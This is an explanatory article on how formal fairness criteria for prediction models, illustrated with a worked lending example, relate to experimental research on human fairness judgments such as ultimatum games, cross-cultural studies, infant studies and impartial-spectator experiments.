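# Human judgments of fairness and formal fairness criteria in machine learning

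## From a sense of fairness to a test for a model

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether models that make predictions about people treat those people fairly. Such a model might estimate whether a borrower will repay or a job applicant will do well, and an institution uses the estimate to decide who gets the loan or the job. People judge whether these decisions are fair, just as they judge wages and taxes, and psychologists and economists have measured judgments of fairness in experiments for decades. Computer scientists mostly work with *fairness criteria*, which are mathematical conditions on a model's predictions, proposed as tests of fairness. One criterion requires a lender to refuse men and women at the same rate. Like this one, the best-known criteria compare results across *protected groups*, which are groups that share a trait such as race or sex.

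Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, argue that a system can satisfy a formal fairness criterion and still strike the people it affects as unjust, because those people also care about respectful treatment, an adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. This is the premise of a project that was still in its theoretical phase when they wrote, so they don't measure how often this happens. But the worry is reasonable, and it raises the practical problem of how to turn a sense of fairness into a condition that a model passes or fails.

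### Three separate questions

What people judge to be fair is a question for psychology, what is fair is a question for ethics, and what condition a model can pass or fail is a question for machine learning. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

Economists used to debate whether people care about fairness at all. Fehr and Wu (2026), in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, regard the question as largely settled. In anonymous one-off experiments, many people reject unfair offers and punish unfair behaviour, even when this costs them money and can't improve their reputation. Fehr and Wu consider it still open which standard people apply in which situation. People may want equal shares, rewards for merit, or help for those in need, and they also judge the procedure that led to the result. These findings are descriptive, so an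 experimenter who finds that most participants favoured equal shares has learned what those participants prefer.

Evidence about what people perceive as fair supports a conclusion about what is fair only with a further premise, which researchers don't always state. Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, set out to identify the mathematical definition that best captures lay people's perception of fairness, and they presented this as a descriptive project. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects that they also treat the best-matching definition as the most appropriate one to use. That step assumes that people are good judges of fairness and that they broadly agree. Cooper's counterexample is affirmative action in the United States, which some Americans see as a remedy for past discrimination and others as reverse discrimination,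 so an average of their views would describe neither group.

The objection seems right, but it rules out only one inference. What people find fair is still evidence about which decisions they will accept, and asking them can reveal considerations that a model's designers missed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the term "algorithmic fairness" no special moral meaning. It means ordinary fairness in cases where someone uses an algorithm, and people disagree about what it requires just as they do in other cases. The entry also describes a central gap in the literature, which is that scholars talk past one another because they haven't made clear what they take fairness to demand. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) similarly complains that researchers often skip the question in its title and ask how to measure fairness in a model, or how to make a model fair.

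*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives a useful account of what goes wrong when a sense of fairness is turned into a test for a model. Social scientists distinguish a construct, an abstract idea such as socioeconomic status, from its operationalisation, the procedure used to measure it. Income is one operationalisation of socioeconomic status, but an imperfect one, since a student from a wealthy family may earn almost nothing. Fairness is harder still to measure because people disagree about the construct itself. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that the mathematics hides this from the people the model affects. When a model meets one criterion and fails another, the two criteria may be rival ways to measure one idea, or they may measure different ideas. More careful statistics could help only in the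 first case.

### The steps of the task

The work of turning a sense of fairness into a test has a natural order:

1. Find out which fairness principle people apply to the decision at hand. The product is a statement in ordinary words, for instance that people who would repay a loan deserve the same chance of getting one, whatever group they belong to.
2. Write the principle as a criterion. The product is a formula with every term pinned down. Here it could be that, among applicants who would repay, the lender refuses the same share in each group.
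3. Check what the criterion conflicts with. This gives a list of other criteria that cannot hold at the same time, and the circumstances in which they cannot.
4. Choose. The product is one criterion, or several in order of priority, together with the largest gap between groups that the institution will tolerate.
5. Enforce the choice, which yields a changed model or a changed rule for acting on its predictions.
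6. Test the result. This yields a set of numbers for each group, which either fall within the tolerated gap or don't.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a similar scheme from political science in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate generative AI systems. They start from a broad concept with many meanings, narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments to measure it, and then question the validity of the resulting measurements. Their reason for separating the definition from the instruments also applies here, because a person who can't read a formula can still say whether a definition leaves out something important, provided that somebody writes the definition down before writing the formulas. They also note that people rarely follow these steps strictly in order, and often return to revise the definition because of problems with cost or feasibility.

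Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, had 18 people with no AI training go through a small version of this process for a model that rates people as good or bad credit risks. In sessions of about an hour and a half, each participant first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight existing criteria as illustrations, and the participants built their own on a screen, set the amount of unfairness they would accept, and saw how the model did. One participant's criterion was the share of foreign workers rated as good risks by the model, among those who had paid late in the past but were in fact good risks. Participants could also write rules about the procedure, such as giving gender no weight in the model. The study shows that lay people can turn a vague notion of fairness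 into a computable condition if they have help, but with only 18 participants, and with researchers helping to structure their ideas, it can't show what the public at large would want.

There is less agreement on how to choose a criterion than on how to carry out the other steps. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) offers a flowchart based on twelve considerations, including whether the data are biased and which kind of mistake matters more. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), stakeholders learn what the criteria mean and state their individual preferences, then meet as a team to negotiate a common one. A flowchart is quicker, but whoever draws it has already made some of the value judgments. Will Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* distinguishes two main uses for the chosen criterion, evaluating a system for bias and constraining a model's training to reduce bias,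 which correspond to testing and enforcing in the list above.

### What a prediction model produces

Most of this research deals with models that predict whether an *outcome* will occur. For a lender, the outcome is default, or the borrower's failure to repay. Somebody has to decide what counts as the outcome, and the decision can matter a great deal. Jacobs and Wallach describe health-care models that used patients' future costs as a proxy for their needs. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs turned out not to be similarly healthy.

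The model uses a person's recorded data, such as income and credit history, to compute a *score*, its estimated probability that the outcome will occur. The user then sets a *threshold*, a cut-off above which the model flags the person. In the spam filter example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance that an email is spam, and the threshold determines whether the email goes to the spam folder. *Classification*, a chapter in the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains how to set the threshold. If wrongly flagging someone is as bad as wrongly failing to flag them, a threshold of one half on an ideal score gives the fewest mistakes. If wrongly flagging someone is worse, the threshold should be higher.

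Once the model has either flagged each person or not, and the outcome has either occurred or not, every case falls into one of four cells. Statisticians call the table a confusion matrix. For the lender it looks like this:

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (refused)** | True positive: a correct refusal | False positive: a refusal of someone who would have repaid |
| **Not flagged (accepted)** | False negative: a loan to someone who defaults | True negative: a loan that comes back |

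DS100's *From Probabilities to Classification* points out that the term "positive" comes from disease testing. It doesn't mean "good" here, and a positive result is often bad news for the person who gets it. In the lending case, some authors have the model predict repayment instead of default. The two kinds of error then swap names, and a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults.

Each relevant rate is one part of this table divided by another. In the formulas, Y = 1 means the person would default, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags them, and the vertical bar means "among people for whom".

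- The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs, P(Y = 1). It describes the group and does not depend on the model.
- The *share flagged* is P(Ŷ = 1).
- The *false negative rate* is the share not flagged among people for whom the outcome occurs, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1).
- The *false positive rate* is the share wrongly flagged among people for whom the outcome does not occur, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0).
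- The *positive predictive value* is the share for whom the outcome occurs among people whom the model flags, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1).
- *Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are correct, P(Ŷ = Y).

Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and can be the most misleading. In a group where 20% would default, a tool that flags nobody is 80% accurate but useless to the lender. The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are also easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false positives. The false positive rate is a fraction of the people who would repay, while the positive predictive value is a fraction of the people the tool flags.

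To check a model for fairness between groups, an analyst fills in the table separately for each group and compares the rates. *Group Fairness Metrics*, from an online course book by Hilde Weerts, calls this a disaggregated analysis and notes that group fairness criteria differ mainly in which rate must be equal across groups.

### Two groups of loan applicants

Suppose a lender uses a tool that flags applicants whose estimated chance of default is above a threshold, and the lender refuses everyone flagged. There are 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 500 would default if they got the loan. The tool flags 500 applicants in this group, of whom 400 would default. In group B, 200 would default. The tool flags 200, of whom 160 would default.

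The remaining cells follow by subtraction. In group A, the tool wrongly flags 100 people (500 − 400), misses 100 defaulters (500 − 400), and correctly lets the other 400 people through. In group B, it wrongly flags 40 people, misses 40 defaulters, and correctly lets 760 people through.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Share flagged | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
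| False negative rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 400 / 500 = 80% | 160 / 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| Accuracy | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 920 / 1,000 = 92% |

The round numbers keep the arithmetic easy. For comparison, Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. The tool in this example happens to flag as many people in each group as would default, so the share flagged equals the base rate in both groups. A real tool need not do this.

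The example also assumes that the lender knows which refused applicants would have repaid. In practice, lenders can't observe these false positives, because someone who never gets a loan never has the chance to repay it. As *Classification* explains, the usual mathematics assumes that acting on a prediction has no effect on the outcome, which is often untrue once people use the predictions.

The same 2,000 decisions can be used to argue that the tool is fair or unfair to group A. The lender can point out that the groups have the same positive predictive value, since four out of five flagged applicants in each would default, and the same false negative rate, since the tool misses one in five defaulters in each. An applicant from group A who would have repaid can point to the false positive rate. The tool refuses one in five applicants like her, but only one in twenty of those in group B who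 would have repaid. She can add that it flags half of her group but a fifth of group B, and that it is less accurate for her group, with errors in 20% of cases compared with 8%.

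## How experiments reveal the human sense of fairness

The lender and the applicant from group A can agree on every number in that table and still disagree about whether the tool is fair. Asking which principle each of them is applying is only worthwhile if the sense of fairness behind such complaints is real. If it is a bargaining tactic, or a habit found only in a few rich countries, a lender has little reason to build a test around it. Economists have studied whether it is real mainly by having people divide money, and psychologists by watching how infants and children react to a division.

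### The ultimatum game

The best-known experiment is a two-move bargaining game that the economist Werner Güth paid for with part of a grant of 1,000 German marks he received in 1977. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both players receive nothing. If both players want only money, and each knows this about the other, the responder will accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the smallest positive amount possible.

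Few people played that way in the experiments that Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published in 1982. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 21 pairs divided between 4 and 10 marks. The mean offer was 37%, and seven proposers offered exactly half. When experienced players played the game a week later, the mean offer fell to 32%, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

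In ultimatum games, rejections reveal more about fairness than offers do. A proposer who offers 40% may be fair-minded or just afraid of a refusal, but a responder who turns down 20% gives up real money for nothing in return. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that a concern for efficiency can't explain this either, because a rejection destroys the whole sum.

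Later experiments reproduced the pattern many times. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that university students most often offer half and reject an offer of 20% about half the time.

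Higher stakes have only a modest effect on behavior. In one Indonesian experiment, the sum was worth three months' income, and 57% of proposers still offered between 40% and 50% of it. Responders reject offers less often when the sum is large. Reviews disagree about how proposers react. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that they offer a smaller share of a larger sum, while Henrich and colleagues report that they tend to offer slightly more.

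Experimenters can separate fairness from fear of refusal by taking away the responder's right to refuse. In this version, called the dictator game, students most often give nothing, and the mean gift is usually between 20% and 30% of the money. Fear of refusal therefore probably explains a good part of the typical ultimatum offer, but not all of it.

The equal split also depends on the money being a windfall. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, and the usual offer dropped to around a third. This is roughly the split one would expect if players thought each side's share should be proportional to what it had paid. The same idea may explain why players split the money equally when neither has done anything to earn it.

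### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a simple model of *inequity aversion*, a willingness to give up money for a more equal result. For two people, with payoffs xᵢ for oneself and xⱼ for the other, a person's utility (how much they value the outcome) is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

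Each "max" term equals the gap if the gap is positive and zero otherwise, so only one penalty applies at a time. A person who is behind loses α for every unit of shortfall, and a person who is ahead loses β for every unit of lead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also keep β between 0 and 1, because someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to shrink their lead. α has no upper limit. Someone with an α of 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other person lose $1.25.

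The model gives the smallest share that a responder will accept. Set the total at 1 and suppose the proposer offers a share s that is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by (1 − s) − s, which is 1 − 2s. Accepting is therefore worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and no gap between them, so it is worth 0. The responder accepts if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0
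s(1 + 2α) ≥ α
s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

With an α of 0.5, the smallest acceptable share is 0.5 / 2, or 25%. With an α of 2, it is 2 / 5, or 40%. The threshold stays below 50% however large α becomes, so nobody in the model rejects an equal split.

Giving away one more dollar costs the proposer a dollar but closes the gap by two, which is worth 2β to the proposer. A proposer whose offer can't be refused will therefore share only if β is above 0.5. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) averaged 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. This α implies a refusal threshold of about 24%, close to where many student responders start to refuse. This β implies that a person with average preferences would keep everything in the dictator game, as many students do.

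In dictator games, many students give away about a fifth of the money, which Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain. Its penalties for inequality are linear, so it predicts that a dictator gives either nothing or half, except when β, the weight on the dislike of being ahead, is exactly 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt concede that this dislike isn't linear for a fair number of people.

The model is better at explaining why people can look fair in one setting and ruthless in another. In an experiment run in four countries, nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept only the highest. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting virtually the whole sum. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their model predicts this result however much the players dislike inequality. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result, so each does better by outbidding the others.

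Behaviour is not reliable evidence of approval. People accept deals they consider unfair when refusing wouldn't change anything, and taking the only loan available doesn't mean a borrower endorses its terms.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

Almost all of these players were university students. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) tested whether the results held more widely by running the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with stakes worth a day or two's wages.

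Mean offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia. In industrial societies the mean is typically close to 44%. Responders differed even more. The Machiguenga rejected only one offer, although over three quarters of their offers were below 30%. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 24% of all offers and 43% of offers of 20% or less. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders rejected offers of more than half about as often as low ones.

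That last finding contradicts the Fehr–Schmidt model, in which everyone accepts half or more. Henrich and colleagues explain it by local custom. In these societies, accepting a large gift puts the recipient in a subordinate position and creates a debt that the giver can call in at any time. The researchers suggest that players compared the unfamiliar game to situations they knew. The Orma of Kenya, given a related game about contributing to a common pot, quickly named it after *harambee*, their system of village collections for schools and roads, and contributed generously.

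The researchers also ranked the societies by how much people rely on markets and by how much they gain from working together. The two rankings jointly explained 68% of the variation in mean offers, while age, sex and relative wealth explained almost none of it. The 68% is a rough figure because there were fewer than twenty groups. Offers tended to be higher where people relied more on markets, though one might have guessed that markets make people less generous.

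No society matched the selfish prediction. Hadza proposers came closest, offering about what would earn them the most money, but Hadza responders kept refusing substantial sums. It is hard to say how much of the variation concerns fairness, since a Gnau player who turns down 60% because of the obligations it might bring isn't necessarily judging the split unfair. The experiments make it risky to treat the equal split as the human default, and riskier still to assume that a fairness standard measured in one country will hold in another.

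### Infants and children

Although custom shapes behaviour this strongly, Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, think that children don't learn fairness from scratch in each society. They review experiments in which an infant watches, for example, a cartoon animal hand out strawberries to two others, sometimes equally and sometimes not. Infants tend to look longer at events they didn't expect, so a longer look at the unequal division suggests that they expected an equal one. In other experiments, the infant chooses between a fair and an unfair distributor.

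Surian and colleagues cite evidence that infants expect equal division at 4 months and prefer fair distributors at 4 and 9 months. Toddlers expect rewards to match each recipient's work. Babies may simply like symmetry, so the better studies control for it. When experimenters replaced the recipients with lifeless objects, infants no longer favoured whoever made the symmetrical movements. Infants also did not look longer at unequal piles that were already in place when a screen was removed, which suggests that they were reacting to the act of dividing.

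The evidence from infants still warrants caution. In one study, 15-month-olds who heard praise looked longer at the unfair character, and researchers took this as a sign that the infants had noticed a mismatch. 13-month-olds who heard scolding also looked longer at the unfair character, but the researchers interpreted this as a match. When longer looks at either character can support the hypothesis, researchers are more likely to find a pattern in noise.

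The only published comparison with infants from small-scale societies found that responses to unequal divisions differed between groups. Among children aged 12 to 20 months, Swedish infants looked longer at unequal divisions, Kikuyu infants in Kenya looked equally long at equal and unequal ones, and Samburu infants, also in Kenya, looked longer at equal ones.

Surian and colleagues describe the support for their view as initial and call for replications across many laboratories. Such a replication has already cast doubt on a related, long-reported finding that infants prefer a character who helps another to one who hinders. When the ManyBabies consortium repeated that experiment in 37 laboratories, only about half the infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. The experiment tested helping, not dividing resources, so it doesn't refute the fairness results, but many of those rest on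 similar choices by small samples of infants.

The evidence from older children is firmer, because they have to give up something themselves to reject a division. For *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, leaving both with none. In all seven societies, children came to refuse divisions that gave them less than their partner, which in Fehr and Schmidt's terms is an aversion to being behind. Older children also showed an aversion to being ahead, by refusing divisions that gave them more, but only in Canada, Uganda and the United States.

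### Other animals

In 2003 the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported something similar in capuchin monkeys. The monkeys had learned to trade a token for a piece of cucumber. Capuchins much prefer grapes, and after seeing a neighbour get one for the same token, they often refused to trade or rejected the cucumber.

Monkeys' refusal of cucumber when a neighbour gets a grape became famous as evidence that a sense of fairness is older than our species, but inequity aversion of the Fehr–Schmidt kind can't explain it. A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game leaves both players with nothing, whereas a monkey that refuses cucumber falls further behind, because the neighbour keeps its grape. The refusal could be a protest against the experimenter. It could also be disappointment, since a monkey that has just seen a grape may have hoped for one whether or not a neighbour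 was eating it.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Oded Ritov and colleagues pooled data from 23 studies of 18 species and found no evidence that animals refuse food because another animal has received more. Güth and Kocher note that chimpanzees in bargaining experiments come closer than humans to the purely selfish player of economic theory, although researchers have seen fair sharing in other primates. Refusals are only one way to look for a sense of fairness, but on the current evidence the capuchin result is a weak basis for claims about how that sense evolved.

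### Why people might have evolved to care

If the human sense of fairness is unusual, it needs an explanation specific to humans. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, propose one based on partner choice. They imagine our ancestors competing for places in joint ventures such as a hunt. Someone who offered partners too little would lose them to somebody else, and someone who offered too much would attract partners who exploited them, so the best policy was to share burdens and benefits impartially. Over many generations, this pressure could have produced people who care about fairness for its own sake, even in a laboratory where no partner can leave.

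The theory fits several of the findings above. It explains why offers reflect what each side contributed, and it suggests that offers should be larger where people depend more on working together, as Henrich and colleagues found.

One objection is that a market for partners should also reward luck. A hunter who inherited the best spear is as valuable a partner as one who spent a year making it, so others should compete for both. Yet people often distinguish between earned and unearned advantages. A defender can reply that effort predicts what a partner will contribute next time far better than luck does. This reply works for a single lucky day, but much less well for lasting luck such as inherited wealth or inborn talent. Baumard and colleagues themselves list talent alongside effort among the things that influence how people divide resources.

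Warneken (2013), in *From partner choice to equity*, raises a different objection, that the theory leaves out need. People think it fair to give more to those who are badly off, including those who can't cooperate and so have nothing to offer as partners. Children start with equality and rewards for work, and adjust for need when they are older. Treating help for the needy as a kind of insurance among partners doesn't explain why people would help those who were never going to be partners.

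Warneken also points out that chimpanzees choose partners too. They prefer skilled collaborators and those who have chosen them before. If partner choice were enough to produce a human moral sense, chimpanzees should have more of one. Partner choice therefore seems a plausible part of the explanation, but it seems to explain sharing among collaborators better than fairness in general.

### Fairness and harm

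Psychologists also disagree about whether fairness is a moral concern in its own right. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who developed moral foundations theory, argue that moral judgment rests on several separate, partly innate concerns. They originally listed care for others, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and a later version of the theory splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Kurt Gray and colleagues argue instead that all moral judgment is based on perceiving harm. As evidence, they report that people who read about disgusting acts and call them harmless still associate them with harm on indirect measures.

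Surian and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with unfair divisions. Their review opens with a small girl who complains that her teacher has favourites. When her father asks why the teacher shouldn't, she answers, "Because the other children will feel bad!" Infants also seem to link fairness with helping. At 10 months, they expected a character to divide things fairly if they had seen it help someone, but not if they had seen it hinder someone. Other researchers argued that the two concerns are separate because infants seemed to prefer helpers in their first year and fair distributors only in their second. The newer results at 4 and 9 months undercut that argument, if they hold up.

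None of this shows that fairness is a concern about harm. Infants may just expect a character who is nasty in one way to be nasty in others. The ultimatum game is also hard to explain if fairness is a concern about harm. A responder who is offered 20% gains money by accepting and loses it only by rejecting the offer. If the low offer harms them, the harm must be the insult or getting less than they were due, but deciding what they were due already requires a standard of fairness.

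The same difficulty arises with the lender. Suppose a better tool halved the false positive rate in both groups, from 20% to 10% in group A and from 5% to 2.5% in group B. It would do less harm because it would wrongly refuse fewer people, but a group A applicant who would repay would still be four times as likely to be refused as a group B applicant who would also repay. Many people would think the group A applicant still had a complaint. A count of harms wouldn't reveal that complaint, though Gray may be right that a feeling of harm accompanies every complaint of this kind.

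### What remains open

Fehr and Wu regard the existence of fairness concerns as settled and add that purely selfish people are a minority. These concerns also affect behaviour outside the laboratory. In one large administrative dataset, unequal raises within firms made the workers who received less considerably more likely to quit.

Researchers are less confident about how to infer a person's standard of fairness from a choice. In many experiments people judge a division between two others, which reveals what they think is fair but not what they would give up for it. In the ultimatum game people have money at stake, which makes it harder to tell what they think is fair. A proposer who offers 30% may believe that 30% is fair, or may believe in equal shares but care about them only moderately. Researchers also know little about when a fair procedure makes a bad outcome acceptable. They know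 little about how people judge a distribution across thousands of people, since most of the classic games involve two players or a small group.

The most awkward gap when testing a model is whom people compare themselves with. In a two-player game the answer is usually obvious. At work the comparison group might be the team, the occupation or the whole firm, and Fehr and Wu cite evidence that people find inequality among their co-workers, or among people with the same education, much more unfair than inequality in society at large. The applicant from group A compares herself with people in group B who would also have repaid. If she instead compared everyone the tool flagged in her group with everyone it flagged in the other, she would find no difference to complain about.

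## Finding which fairness principle people apply

The applicant from group A chooses whom to compare herself with, and she also applies a *fairness principle*, a rule for judging whether a division or decision is fair. Her principle is that people who would repay deserve the same treatment, which is a version of the merit principle. Someone else might think that loans should go first to those who need them most, or that the lender may do as it likes with its own money.

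Fehr and Wu name four principles that people use to judge who should get what. Equality means everyone gets the same, as when every adult can get a vaccine. Merit means rewards depend on effort, contribution or performance. Need means people who have less get more, as at a soup kitchen. Entitlement means people keep whatever they got under legitimate rules, even if they got it by luck. *Procedural fairness* is separate because it concerns how someone makes a decision rather than who gets what.

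### From one principle to several

For a long time, many psychologists tried to explain judgments of fairness with merit alone. In 1965 J. Stacy Adams published equity theory, in which "equity" means that rewards are in proportion to merit. A person p looks at their own outcomes (O), such as pay and status, and their own inputs (I), such as effort and skill, and compares them with those of another person, a. The exchange seems fair to p if

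Oₚ / Iₚ = Oₐ / Iₐ

Someone who earns $600 for 30 hours and someone who earns $400 for 20 hours both get $20 an hour, so neither has a complaint if hours are the only input. If the second person's pay rises to $500, they get $25 an hour and the first person is underpaid by comparison. Adams predicted that the overpaid person would feel uncomfortable too. In an experiment that gave this some support, he and William Rosenbaum hired students as interviewers and told half of them that they weren't qualified for their wage. Those students did more interviews per hour than the others, as if to earn the money. Critics replied that they may have worked harder to protect their pride after being called unqualified.

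The formula doesn't specify what counts as an input, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use it. An older worker may count years of service while a younger colleague counts output, and each can then conclude from the same payroll that the other is overpaid.

Morton Deutsch argued in 1975 that merit is only one of several principles, and that the choice among them depends on what a group is trying to achieve. He expected groups to favor merit when their main goal is economic productivity, equality when it is maintaining good social relations, and need when it is people's welfare and development. A family can use all three in a day by sharing dinner equally, paying a teenager to wash the car, and giving most of its attention to a sick child. Lenders also have different goals. A commercial bank wants its money back, while a fund that lends to flood victims exists to help people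 in trouble, so the same refusal could seem reasonable from the bank but outrageous from the fund.

Goudarzi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Neoliberalism and the Ideological Construction of Equity Beliefs* that psychologists still privilege merit and have overstated its importance, partly because of how researchers design experiments. When players divide a windfall, merit and equality both imply an even split, so researchers can't tell from the usual ultimatum and dictator games which principle players are applying. When players' contributions differ, people apply different principles. In a 2007 experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, students chose how much to invest, and luck determined their rate of return. The researchers estimated that 43.5% of the students favoured equal division whatever had happened, 38.1% wanted to reward the investment but not the luck, and 18.4% thought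 everyone should keep what they had earned.

Goudarzi and colleagues also argue that people learn to favour merit from economic institutions. Using data from more than 160 countries between 1995 and 2019, they find evidence that neoliberal policies, such as privatisation and welfare cuts, strengthen the belief that rewards should follow merit. These data are observational, so something else may have driven both the policies and the belief. Their point about the experiments doesn't depend on this argument, though, and it seems right.

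### Two workers and a spectator

To learn which principle people hold, an experimenter needs a case in which the principles disagree and the person judging has nothing to gain. The impartial-spectator experiment meets both conditions. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, ran a large version of it in the United States and Norway:

1. People on an online labour market complete a short task.
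2. The researchers pair them up and provisionally give one worker $6 and the other nothing. In the luck treatment, a lottery picks the winner. In the merit treatment, the more productive worker wins.
3. A third person, the spectator, learns what decided the winner. The spectator can leave the $6 where it is, move some of it or split it equally.
4. The workers receive whatever the spectator has chosen.

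A third treatment uses the lottery again but makes redistribution wasteful, so that every $2 the winner gives up brings the loser only $1.

Each spectator makes only one choice, which isn't enough to identify that person's principle. Someone who leaves all the money with the more productive worker may think better performance deserves more money, or may accept any result. The researchers can only estimate how common each view is in the population, by comparing the treatments. Suppose that in the luck treatment, 60 of every 100 spectators split the money equally, 10 move some of it and 30 leave it all with the winner. Suppose also that in the merit treatment, 20 of every 100 split it equally and 80 let the winner keep more than half.

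- *Egalitarians* find both kinds of inequality unfair. They are the 20% who split the money equally even though performance decided the winner.
- *Libertarians* find both kinds fair, as long as nobody broke the rules. They are the 30% who leave everything with a lottery winner.
- *Meritocrats* accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. In the merit treatment 80% accept some inequality, and in the luck treatment 40% do, so the difference of 40% is the share of meritocrats.

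The other 10% fit none of these views, because they let a lottery winner keep a bonus but not the whole prize.

Outside the laboratory, performance and luck usually affect the same pay packet. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, give a formula for each view that covers this case. Worker i produces aᵢ units and sells them at a price pᵢ that is outside the worker's control, and the two workers together earn X. Worker i's fair income is then

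- X / 2 for an egalitarian,
- X · aᵢ / (aᵢ + aⱼ) for a meritocrat,
- X · aᵢpᵢ / (aᵢpᵢ + aⱼpⱼ) for a libertarian.

Say one worker makes 20 units that happen to sell for $1 each, and the other makes 10 that happen to sell for $4 each. They earn $20 and $40, so X is $60.

| View | Worker who made 20 units | Worker who made 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | $30 | $30 |
| Meritocratic | $40 | $20 |
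| Libertarian | $20 | $40 |

The last two views recommend opposite divisions here, though people often group them together as support for the market. The libertarian view is the form of the entitlement principle that these experiments can detect. They can't detect whether people apply a principle of need, because spectators learn nothing about how the workers live. A lender who copied the design would have to add that information to test for need.

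Americans left more inequality in place than Norwegians did. The researchers measured it with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the gap between their incomes divided by the sum, so it is 1 if the winner keeps everything and 0 if both get the same. Across the treatments it averaged 0.43 in the United States and 0.24 in Norway. Meritocrats were about equally common in the two countries, at 37.5% in the United States and 42.5% in Norway, so belief in merit does not seem to explain the difference. The United States had more libertarians and fewer egalitarians than Norway. Conservatives accepted more inequality than other people in both countries, but this gap was smaller than the one between the countries.

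### Sixty countries

The same team, with Erik Sørensen, then repeated the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, reports the results. The spectators came from the 2018 Gallup World Poll, with at least 1,000 in each country. They could leave the split at $6 and $0, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3.

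Worldwide, people cared much more about where an inequality came from than about the cost of removing it. In their first presentation of results, slides also called *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) reported that the average Gini was 0.259 higher when performance rather than luck decided the winner, but only 0.050 higher when redistribution was wasteful. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, an article about the 2025 working paper, gives averages of 0.366 for luck, 0.678 for performance and 0.417 for luck with wasteful redistribution, which implies effects of 0.312 and 0.051. In both sets of figures, the source of the inequality mattered five or six times as much as the waste. This result is awkward for economists, who have long treated waste as the main argument against redistribution.

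Most of the disagreement between countries is about luck. Norwegian spectators accepted the least inequality and Chinese spectators the most. Co-author Bertil Tungodden told Science Norway that the libertarian view was most common in China and India (*Which inequalities do people think are okay?*). The 2020 slides also show the smallest difference between luck and performance in those two countries, and the largest in Canada and Australia. Meritocrats are more common in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between their share and the logarithm of national income per person. Ingvild Almås told AlphaGalileo that they are also more common in democratic, equal and individualistic countries (*Luck or merit?*). The correlation can't show whether people who value merit build such institutions or learn to value merit from living under them.

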